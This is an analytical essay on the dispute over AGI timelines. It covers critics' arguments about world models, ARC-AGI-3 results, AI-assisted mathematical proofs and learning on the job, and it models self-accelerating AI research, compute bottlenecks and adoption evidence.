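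Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, traces this pattern to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that expert-level checkers is easier for computers than the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec argued that this was because movement had evolved for far longer than abstract reasoning. If he was right, AI has done the easy part first, and its success at hard mathematics doesn't show that it will soon be able to do housework.

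Progress in robotics is real but uneven. At another Seoul event in October, the AMI Labs researcher Quentin Garrido presented a study in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks, as 김 reports in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (2026). That rate is far below what a factory or a family would accept. Garrido proposed pairing a world model with a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements. Developers usually build vision-language-action models on pretrained vision-and-language models, so even at LeCun's own company, one proposal adds to existing technology rather than replacing it.

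It is harder to say whether language models already contain world models. 虎嗅网's *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who complains that "world model" has come to mean whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows what one is supposed to include. Keyon Vafa and colleagues explored the question in a 2024 experiment by training a language model on turn-by-turn taxi directions in New York. It gave good routes almost every time. But when the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its accuracy fell to about two-thirds, whereas a person with a mental map would have driven around the closures.

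The taxi experiment shows that a model can predict sequences very well without having learned the structure behind them. It is weaker evidence about today's systems, because that model was trained only on directions. A better test of LeCun's claim would be to put a current system in an unfamiliar world without instructions and see whether it can work out the rules and make plans.

### Learning something new

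In 2019, the researcher François Chollet argued that AI developers were wrong to measure intelligence by skill at known tasks, because a system can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data. He proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To test for this, he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that people find easy and that prior knowledge hardly helps with. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

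In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. People can solve every game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player must explore to get information, build a model that predicts what each action does, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

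| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Frontier models at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 | – | Under 1% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 79% | – |

The May 2025 figure comes from the ARC-AGI-2 launch paper by Chollet and colleagues, and the March figure comes from ARC Prize's launch paper for ARC-AGI-3. The November figures come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize on GPT-6.2 Astra.

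The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had campaigned for this change. In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had settled an old conjecture in mathematics, did badly at simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with its reasoning retained and the history compressed.

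*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's score to its harness, the software that connects a model to a test. This seems too harsh. The adapted setup supplies no knowledge of the games. It keeps the model from losing its train of thought, a problem human players don't face. The setup also can't explain the whole score, since the same two settings only tripled a low score in July, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% without the adapted setup. But without it, GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own notes and lost more than a third of its score.

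Chollet's argument centered on efficiency, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. That looks very much like building and using a world model in an unfamiliar environment.

The 99.9% run was expensive, at about $19,000, but cheap systems have improved too. ARC Prize holds a yearly contest whose winning programs are open source and run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best contest score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that the winner on ARC-AGI-3 reached 72.56%.

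The claim that deep learning systems can't learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently therefore looks much weaker, though there are two reservations. Developers knew what kind of games ARC-AGI-3 contains and could have trained their models on thousands of similar ones, so part of the score may reflect that practice rather than efficient learning, as Chollet warned. The games also take place on a flat grid where things move only when the player does. They are more like chess or coding than working in a kitchen, so LeCun can accept the whole result and still maintain that the physical world is different.

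### The mathematics of 2026

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data but fail, sometimes absurdly, on others. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared eight months before ChatGPT was released.

Open problems in mathematics are a natural test of this because no training text contains the solution. De Toffoli and Duede list the year's main results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, came out in September, and hundreds of other solutions followed in October. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution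 of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers within a day and found every step valid.

Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it shows less than people think. His *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026) gives three reasons. An exceptional mathematician guided the work for months. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that took at least hundreds of people years to build, and fields such as medicine have nothing like it. Most important, mathematics allows formal checking, which is hard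 to achieve in other fields. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a triumph of computing that led to little outside chess.

The point about guidance holds for this proof, but it is becoming less true in general. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in the same month a 16-year-old school student, running her own AI pipeline on a laptop, produced solutions to several conjectures in combinatorics. She presumably did not have decades of mathematical experience to draw on. But the article also notes that people choose the problems and suggest the opening strategies.

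The Deep Blue comparison is weaker still. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model.

The argument from checking is much better, and Marcus can fairly say he made it in 2024, before the results. When software can check answers, developers can train a model on millions of attempts, and users can let it retry until an answer passes. Neither is possible when success is a matter of taste or takes five years to appear. The weaker results in open-ended work fit this explanation. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

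Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, sees nearly the same limit to current methods as Marcus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which Yudkowsky says includes making better AI. They therefore disagree mainly about how much of what matters can be tested. AI research is only partly testable, because a computer can measure whether a training method lowers a model's error but not whether a research question is worth asking.

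De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a proof should give people insight, and nobody has read this one through. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician, says that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". This is a serious complaint about what mathematics is for, but it has little bearing on timelines. The theorem is proved, and a system that always fails outside its training data couldn't have helped prove it.

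### Learning on the job, and from less

Dwarkesh Patel's doubts came from trying to use language models in his own business. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that employees are valuable less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to take in context, notice mistakes and improve over months. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are normally fixed after release, so the model doesn't carry what it learns on one job to the next. Users can write longer instructions, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving each new student written notes on how the last one failed.

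Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, took the criticism further on Patel's podcast that September. He said that language models imitate what people say and have no goal in the outside world, so they never learn from experience whether they were right. He thinks an intelligent system should learn from the consequences of its actions throughout its life.

Reinforcement learning addresses part of this, because a model that practises on coding tasks learns from what works. But the learning stops when training stops, and it happens mostly where software can score the result. Developers use memory to get around this limit. An agent can save notes and files, and a project like the Riemann proof builds up a stock of proved results that the model can use months later. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended greatly on what it was able to keep, which shows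 that such memory can work well but is fragile. However, a game lasts only minutes or hours, and the test doesn't require a player to get better at the work over several months.

Of the critics' arguments, the claim that current AI systems don't learn on the job has weakened the least. It is also the hardest to assess, because most benchmarks consist of separate tasks that each start from scratch, so an AI could score 100% on all of them without ever improving on the job.

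People also learn from far less data. By the age of 13, a child has heard or read roughly 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), roughly a hundred thousand times as much. Defenders of deep learning reply that the child also learns by seeing and touching things, and has a brain that evolution has already shaped. They add that a model needs to learn something only once, because the developer can then copy the model millions of times. This is a good reply for common skills, but it doesn't help with subjects on which little data exists anywhere, such as how one company works or how patients respond to a new drug.

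The last worry is that models need so much data that human-written text will run out. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Progress has continued into that period. Models now generate much of their own training material by attempting problems, and developers keep the attempts that succeed. This works best where answers can be checked, so a shortage of text would shift progress further towards mathematics and software and leave judgement and tacit knowledge behind, which is the uneven pattern that Marcus and LeCun describe.

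### "They are no longer just language models"

Critics often respond to these results by saying that the successful systems are not the ones they criticised. Marcus had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that manipulates explicit symbols. When GPT-6 Astra turned out to write symbolic descriptions of the ARC games, his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating". The Riemann proof also depended on a symbolic program, Lean.

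This argument has some merit. A system that only predicted text, with no reinforcement learning, tools or saved reasoning, would probably have done none of it. Independent evidence also suggests that symbolic methods help. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, it scored 31.53%.

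Whether the reply successfully defends the original prediction depends on what the prediction was. The claim that text prediction alone will never be enough may well be true, but it no longer matters much, because no leading developer relies on text prediction alone. The evidence is against the claim that the companies building language models had the wrong approach and would have to abandon it, since they kept their models and added to them. ARC Prize's account also suggests that GPT-6 Astra developed its symbolic shorthand itself. OpenAI hasn't published the design, as Marcus rightly complains, so a purpose-built symbolic component is possible, but nothing points to one.

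LeCun made a more definite prediction on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. Everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, but he thought that no text explains this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. By October 2026 he was making a narrower claim, that apart from mathematics and software development, AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, as 박 reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026). Both exceptions are large, and software matters more for automating AI research.

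In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains about this kind of retreat. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that AI solving a Millennium Prize problem would be the time to panic. Now, he says, doubters pick a new feat each time and say they will reconsider when AI achieves it. This is true of some people, but a critic is right to change a theory after bad results, provided that the new version makes predictions and the critic admits the old one failed. Marcus's current version does make predictions. He expected GPT-6 Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, and to do best where answers can be checked.

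### From "not enough" to "far off"

Even if the critics are right that scaling alone won't produce AGI, concluding that AGI is decades away also requires assuming that researchers will be slow to find whatever is missing.

Two people with the same doubts about scaling can differ by a factor of two on the probability of AGI by 2032, as a rough calculation shows. If, for illustration, both treat the AAAI figure as their own probability, they see a 76% chance that scaling is not enough and a 24% chance that it is. Suppose both also put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 80% if scaling is enough. That contributes 0.24 × 0.8, or about 19 percentage points, to each total. If scaling is not enough, AGI by 2032 depends on researchers finding the missing pieces and making them work by then. Someone who gives that a 10% chance reaches a total of 27%, while someone who gives it a 50% chance reaches 57%.

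Patel, for example, thought that language models lacked something fundamental, but in the same June 2025 essay he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar work. Most people would consider that a short timeline.

AI systems have gained some missing abilities quickly, while others have been missing for decades. In 2023 critics could reasonably say that language models were unable to reason through long problems. OpenAI released o1, which used reinforcement learning to do that, less than two years after ChatGPT. Models went from under 1% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup in six months. But researchers described in 1989 how neural networks tend to forget old skills as they learn new ones, and they still have no general solution. This forgetting is a large part of why learning on the job is hard for these systems. Moravec's observation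 about robots is a year older. The field now has vastly more money and people than it did then, but forecasts should allow a wider range of dates for solving a problem that has lasted 35 years than for one that critics noticed recently.

The number of missing pieces also matters. If AGI needs three separate advances, and each has a 70% chance of arriving by 2032, the chance of having all three by then is only 34% if they are independent. They probably aren't, since one good idea about memory might solve several problems. And if AI can soon do much of the research, it could speed up the search for all three, so critics of scaling also need a view on how much AI will accelerate AI research.

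### Tests that both sides could accept

At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would complete fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. That may soon change, because the list includes learning a new video game within hours and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Other tasks, such as writing a book of Pulitzer quality, can't be checked automatically. If AI passed the checkable tasks and failed the rest, Marcus would win the bet and the result would support his explanation.

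Sarma and colleagues at RAND suggest two developments that should make people rethink long timelines: AI that completes several-week software projects on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. They intend these as triggers for governments. Marcus is unlikely to accept the first as a reason to rethink, because his theory already predicts success in software. The second is a fairer test if it covers choosing research questions as well as running experiments.

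A test of Chollet's question would need new games from outside the ARC family, and it should include only models that finished training before anyone saw the format. Both sides would agree in advance on what the models may remember. A high score on the first day would counter the suspicion that developers had trained the models in the skill beforehand.

Testing Patel's argument would require a longer experiment. A company could give an AI agent and a group of new employees the same job for six months, and have judges rate the work each month without knowing who did it. The agent could keep any notes. The key question is whether the agent improves as much as the employees do between the first month and the sixth.

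LeCun has practically described a test of his own view, which is whether a robot can do a household chore that a ten-year-old could do, in a home it has never seen and with no training for the task. If a robot that runs on a descendant of today's language models passes, LeCun was wrong about the method. If a robot that runs on one of AMI Labs' world models passes first, he was right about the method, but anyone who had put AGI decades away because world models were missing should expect it sooner.

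## The case for a slower path, and the dispute over self-accelerating research

Other forecasters accept that deep learning works but still expect AGI to take more than a decade. Patel reports that Ege Erdil, for example, predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, an online shop for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. But Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

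In the November conversation, Erdil attributed most of his disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo to the software intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI speeds up AI research while the stock of chips and real data stays roughly fixed. In the version he has in mind, the loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it fizzles out and might compress ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this within three years.

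Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI companies will fully automate their research in 2027 slightly above 50%, and thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. The remaining weaknesses of current systems, such as their need for far more data than people, would "melt away relatively quickly". The number of abilities missing today therefore matters little on his view, though it would matter a great deal if human researchers had to supply them at something like the usual pace.

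### Erdil's reasons, and how his dates have moved

In 2025 Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had just founded a company to automate work, tried to estimate that usual pace in an interview with Patel. Besiroglu counted one big new AI competence about every three years, first playing complex games, then using language, then abstract reasoning. Each had come with roughly a thousandfold increase in training compute. He thought companies could increase compute by another three or four orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizeable share of world output. At the same rate, that would be enough for one more big competence, but he could think of several that might be missing, including coherence over long periods and the ability to act independently.

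The estimate of how much compute each new competence requires is uncertain. Patel objected that reasoning had required perhaps 1% extra compute once a good language model existed. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks easy only because of everything built before it, and that it would have seemed insurmountable in 2015. That is fair, but whatever is missing now could also seem insurmountable and later turn out to need little extra compute. Nobody has a principled way to count competences either.

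Erdil also thinks people focus on the wrong skills. Very few people earn their living by proving theorems. Most jobs combine many small tasks, and the hard part is stringing them together and adjusting when something goes wrong. In a 2025 podcast from Epoch AI, he used chess to extend Moravec's point about evolution. Computers needed roughly a 100,000-fold gain in hardware and software to get from decent club player to world champion. Human brains hardly differ in size, so such a wide spread of ability suggests that evolution never selected for chess. When nearly everyone is about equally good at a skill, such as handling objects, evolution has probably refined it a great deal, and machines will have to match that refinement.

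His own dates have come forward steadily:

| When | Milestone | Erdil's median |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI that could do any job that can in principle be done remotely | About 40 years away, so around 2063 |
| 2025, Epoch AI podcast | The same | About 30 years away, so around 2055 |
| 2025, interview with Patel | AI that can do "literally everything" a remote worker does | Around 2045 |
| November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |

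Erdil's two 2025 answers are ten years apart for practically the same milestone, so any single figure from him needs a wide margin of error. The 2026 milestone may include physical work, which would make it harder and mean that his forecast has moved further than the table suggests.

Revenue influenced Erdil more than any benchmark. In 2023 he thought the leading companies might earn $30–100 billion a year after a decade. By 2025, OpenAI's own forecast of $100 billion in 2029 no longer looked implausible to him. His interviewer at Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett, asked why he didn't "update all the way", since his revisions all seemed to go in one direction. Erdil said he hadn't revised often enough to see a bias, but he has since revised again in the same direction. In 2025 he also thought AI was very far from being able to pick up an unfamiliar Steam game, and he now expects this within about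 a year. His argument about ordinary competence may still be right, but he has underestimated how fast AI acquires that competence.

### Adoption as the slow step

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control.

Narayanan argued for a slower path in a debate with Kokotajlo, Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025). He divides a technology's path into four steps. Researchers invent a new capability. Companies turn it into products. Users learn how to fit the products into their work. Finally, business models, laws and norms adapt, which takes longest. A jump in capability therefore doesn't lead directly to the effects people care about. Narayanan expected the world of 2027 to look more or less like the world of 2025, with the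 changes building up over decades.

Kokotajlo agreed with Narayanan that the economy outside the AI companies would look much the same in 2027. In the *AI 2027* scenario, abilities rise quickly inside the companies that year, and the upheaval comes in 2028, after superintelligence. He thought fully automating the economy would then take about a year, where Narayanan would say decades. Kokotajlo's precedent was the Second World War, when American car factories switched to building aircraft. He assumed that fear of losing to China would make the government remove regulations in the same spirit.

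The argument from slow adoption is weaker against short timelines than it first appears, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for hospitals, courts or insurers to adapt. AI research could therefore become automated in two years even if adoption took thirty years everywhere else.

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments does apply to research inside the laboratory. Narayanan said that computation limits how well people play chess, so machines can far surpass them, but that most tasks are more like writing. He argued that more computation doesn't give writers the knowledge of the world that comes only from trying things on people, settle their disagreements about what good writing is, or raise any ceiling there may be on how persuasive a text can be. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligence, as he defines it, need only be slightly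 better than the best humans at every important task. Narayanan then asked why slightly better AI would cause a dramatic acceleration.

It's a good question, and the answer depends on what happens when many fast copies of such an AI work on AI research.

### When research would accelerate itself

A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a given set of chips. If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed, better software means proportionally more research labour. Doubling the labour rarely doubles the results, since researchers duplicate one another's work and queue for the same machines, so useful effort grows as *S*^λ, where λ is the return to effort. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β measures how quickly. Putting these together gives

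growth rate of *S* = *c* × *S*^(λ−β),

where *c* is a constant. If λ is bigger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If it is smaller, progress continues but slows down. People usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, and progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

With β = 1, each doubling of software takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the doubling before it. That is 0.87 times as long when *r* is 1.2, and 1.23 times as long when *r* is 0.7. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first doubling takes six months:

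| Doubling | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.2 months | 7.4 months |
| 3rd | 4.5 months | 9.1 months |
| 5th | 3.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 10th | 1.7 months | 39 months |
| All ten together | 2.9 years | 15.1 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. A modest difference in *r* determines whether that gain comes within three years or takes fifteen. This is roughly the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts, although neither derived his forecast from this table. If *r* stayed at 1.2, software would double infinitely many times in just under four years. That is impossible, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

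Progress could still be fast if *r* is low, because automating research could produce a large one-off jump in speed, and the slowdown would start from that much higher speed. Suppose software had been doubling every 12 months, automation makes research five times faster, and *r* is only 0.7. The first doubling takes 2.4 months. The first eight take 44 months in total instead of 96, and only the ninth takes longer than a year. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, also expects automation to make AI progress much faster, even if that progress never becomes self-accelerating (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

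### Running out of chips for experiments

Much of AI research consists of training AI systems to see what happens, which takes chips. The model so far treats research as thinking alone and holds the number of chips fixed. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips as a thousand humans would have plenty of ideas but would wait a long time to test them.

If *r* stays at 1.2 but the shortage of chips caps useful effort at five times its starting level, the first two doublings still take 6.0 and 5.2 months. Then effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. The third doubling takes 7.4 months, the fourth about 15 and the fifth about 30. The loop looks explosive for almost a year and then stalls. So even a reliable measurement that *r* is above 1 today wouldn't show that an explosion will go very far.

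Kokotajlo's group had to quantify this for *AI 2027*. One method used a poll asking researchers how much slower they would work with less compute. An AI workforce thinking 30 times faster than people is rather like a company running 30 times faster with a thirtieth of the compute for each unit of working time, so the group applied the slowdown from the poll to the 30-fold gain. It then combined this result with those from other methods, adjusted it downward, and estimated a 25-fold speed-up once AI was slightly better than the best human researchers. The estimate depends heavily on researchers' guesses about how they would work under a shortage none of them has experienced.

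Researchers can work around a shortage of chips. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and a good researcher learns more from a small test than a poor one does from a large test. But Davidson points out that some methods may show their benefits only at a larger scale of training. If much of past progress came from such methods, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would miss them.

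Dwarkesh Patel, who had long argued that progress would be slower, now thinks AI research suits current systems unusually well. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) argues that mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mostly care whether a training recipe works. Patiently trying combinations of known ideas would therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. He cites the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented two years earlier from existing ideas. The parallel is persuasive about where new ideas would come from, but less so about how quickly they could be tested. A computer can check a proof with little compute, while checking a training recipe requires a training run, so the shortage of chips limits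 testing more in AI research than in mathematics.

### What anyone knows about *r*

Direct estimates of *r* don't settle the question. Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied the history of several kinds of software in 2024 and estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and higher in some other fields. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that *r* would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI first automated AI research, with a central estimate of 1.2. Both columns of the table fall well within that range. The historical estimates also come from periods when people did the research and their computers kept improving, so it is very uncertain whether they apply to AI researchers working on fixed chips.

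More recently, METR found that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Davidson uses this finding to examine each link in the self-accelerating research loop. The models' ability rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and the useful research labour that AI supplied seems to have risen by much more than he would have expected from that. He now thinks the link from ability to research labour is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his view only slightly on whether extra labour produces extra progress when chips are scarce, because a twofold speed-up without faster growth in training compute counts against the most extreme bottleneck but not against one that caps progress at several times today's pace. He also slightly raised his estimate of how much progress a given effort yields.

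Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way". That seems to me a correct reading of the model, because the evidence concerns a twofold speed-up, not the tenfold or twentyfold speed-ups that people disagree about.

The speed-up may also have less to do with AI than METR thinks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic had a similar-sized one in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the OpenAI acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then. About a year later, Anthropic may have got the same benefit from training models to reason.

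METR's own figures are consistent with this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated speed-up falls from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes models from other developers. METR also thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, although it still attributes most of the current acceleration to AI.

### How much of the research AI does

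Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from these figures that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, and that near-full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

The rise is striking, but the 26% comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Even if that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly, and the remaining tenth could easily be the part that needs the most judgement. The true effect could be larger than this calculation suggests, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

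Counting code can also overstate gains in research output. Readers discussing a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, considered a research team that spends half its time on non-coding work that nothing can replace. Even free, instant code would only double that team's useful output. If the amount of code rises far more than that, either the extra code is worth less or coding can replace some of the other work, for instance by letting a team try an idea instead of arguing about it.

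Patel reports that daily spending on coding agents by the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer, which shows at least that researchers find the tools useful. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but neither this nor the spending establishes the value of *r*.

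### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November OpenAI published the log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss, of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Companies normally keep these measurements secret. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a pretrained model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better.

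Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

This does not show that AI is making research seven times faster. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored much the same, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training, so the old trend line is unusually flat, and any return to normal pretraining would look dramatic by comparison.

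gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that hardly needs AI researchers at all. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of human ideas and used chips that had been waiting for a training run worth doing. Toby Ord has a more basic worry, that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI acknowledges that the sample of code is small.

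OpenAI's models have broken from the trend in loss, but not from the trends in two indexes of capability, including Epoch AI's. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, describes a METR research note on this difference. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use extra output, so a better pretrained model doesn't always gain as much from thinking for longer.

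Pretraining loss also leaves out a good deal of what models can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and stressed that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much loss misses in open-weight models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, ability still rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The OpenAI record is good evidence that pretraining has started to improve again, which many people had doubted would happen, but it is poor evidence about self-accelerating research.

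### Forecasts of research speed

Expert forecasts don't help much here. The LEAP panel's most relevant questions, from a late 2025 round on AI research and development, used hard programming problems as a sign of how far AI might improve itself. The median expert expected the best score on one benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That score is only five problems out of 15, so it exaggerates how wrong the panel was about AI in general. Still, the panel misjudged near-term progress in coding by enough that its forecasts give weak support to anyone who expects research to stay slow.

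Some people who follow AI research closely, such as Ryan Greenblatt, also underestimated this year's speed-up. But someone who underestimated a twofold speed-up can correct that error without changing their mind about how likely an explosion is.

### What the adoption figures can and can't show

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

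Employment data are harder to interpret. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) covers a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, mostly through reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause. But the decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, when it could do very little office work unaided, so something else must explain at least the early job losses.

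Narayanan and Kapoor would expect numbers like these, with many people trying AI, few relying on it, and profits hardly changing. Kokotajlo would too, because in his scenario the economy looks ordinary until superintelligence arrives. Even Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, thinks it naive to believe that current models could automate all white-collar work (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

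AI companies' revenue has been growing severalfold each year, which is harder to reconcile with the slow view, because customers don't keep multiplying their spending on something they can't fit into their work. Besiroglu said in 2025 that revenue of $100 billion a year wouldn't change his mind much, but that $500 billion would. Much of the revenue so far may come from software firms, though, which can adopt AI most easily.

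### What would settle it

Results from 2027 could help show which explanation of Anthropic's acceleration is right. If the company got a one-off benefit from training models to reason, its index should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI is causing the acceleration, the rate should increase as Claude takes on more of the research, and OpenAI should show a second acceleration after the one in 2024. Either result would be weak evidence unless the companies also disclosed how many chips they used for experiments, since a company that doubled that number might speed up without any help from AI.

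OpenAI's loss record offers a similar check. If gw is right that the improvement comes from a backlog of ideas, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used them up. Another year at the present slope would be hard to explain by a backlog.

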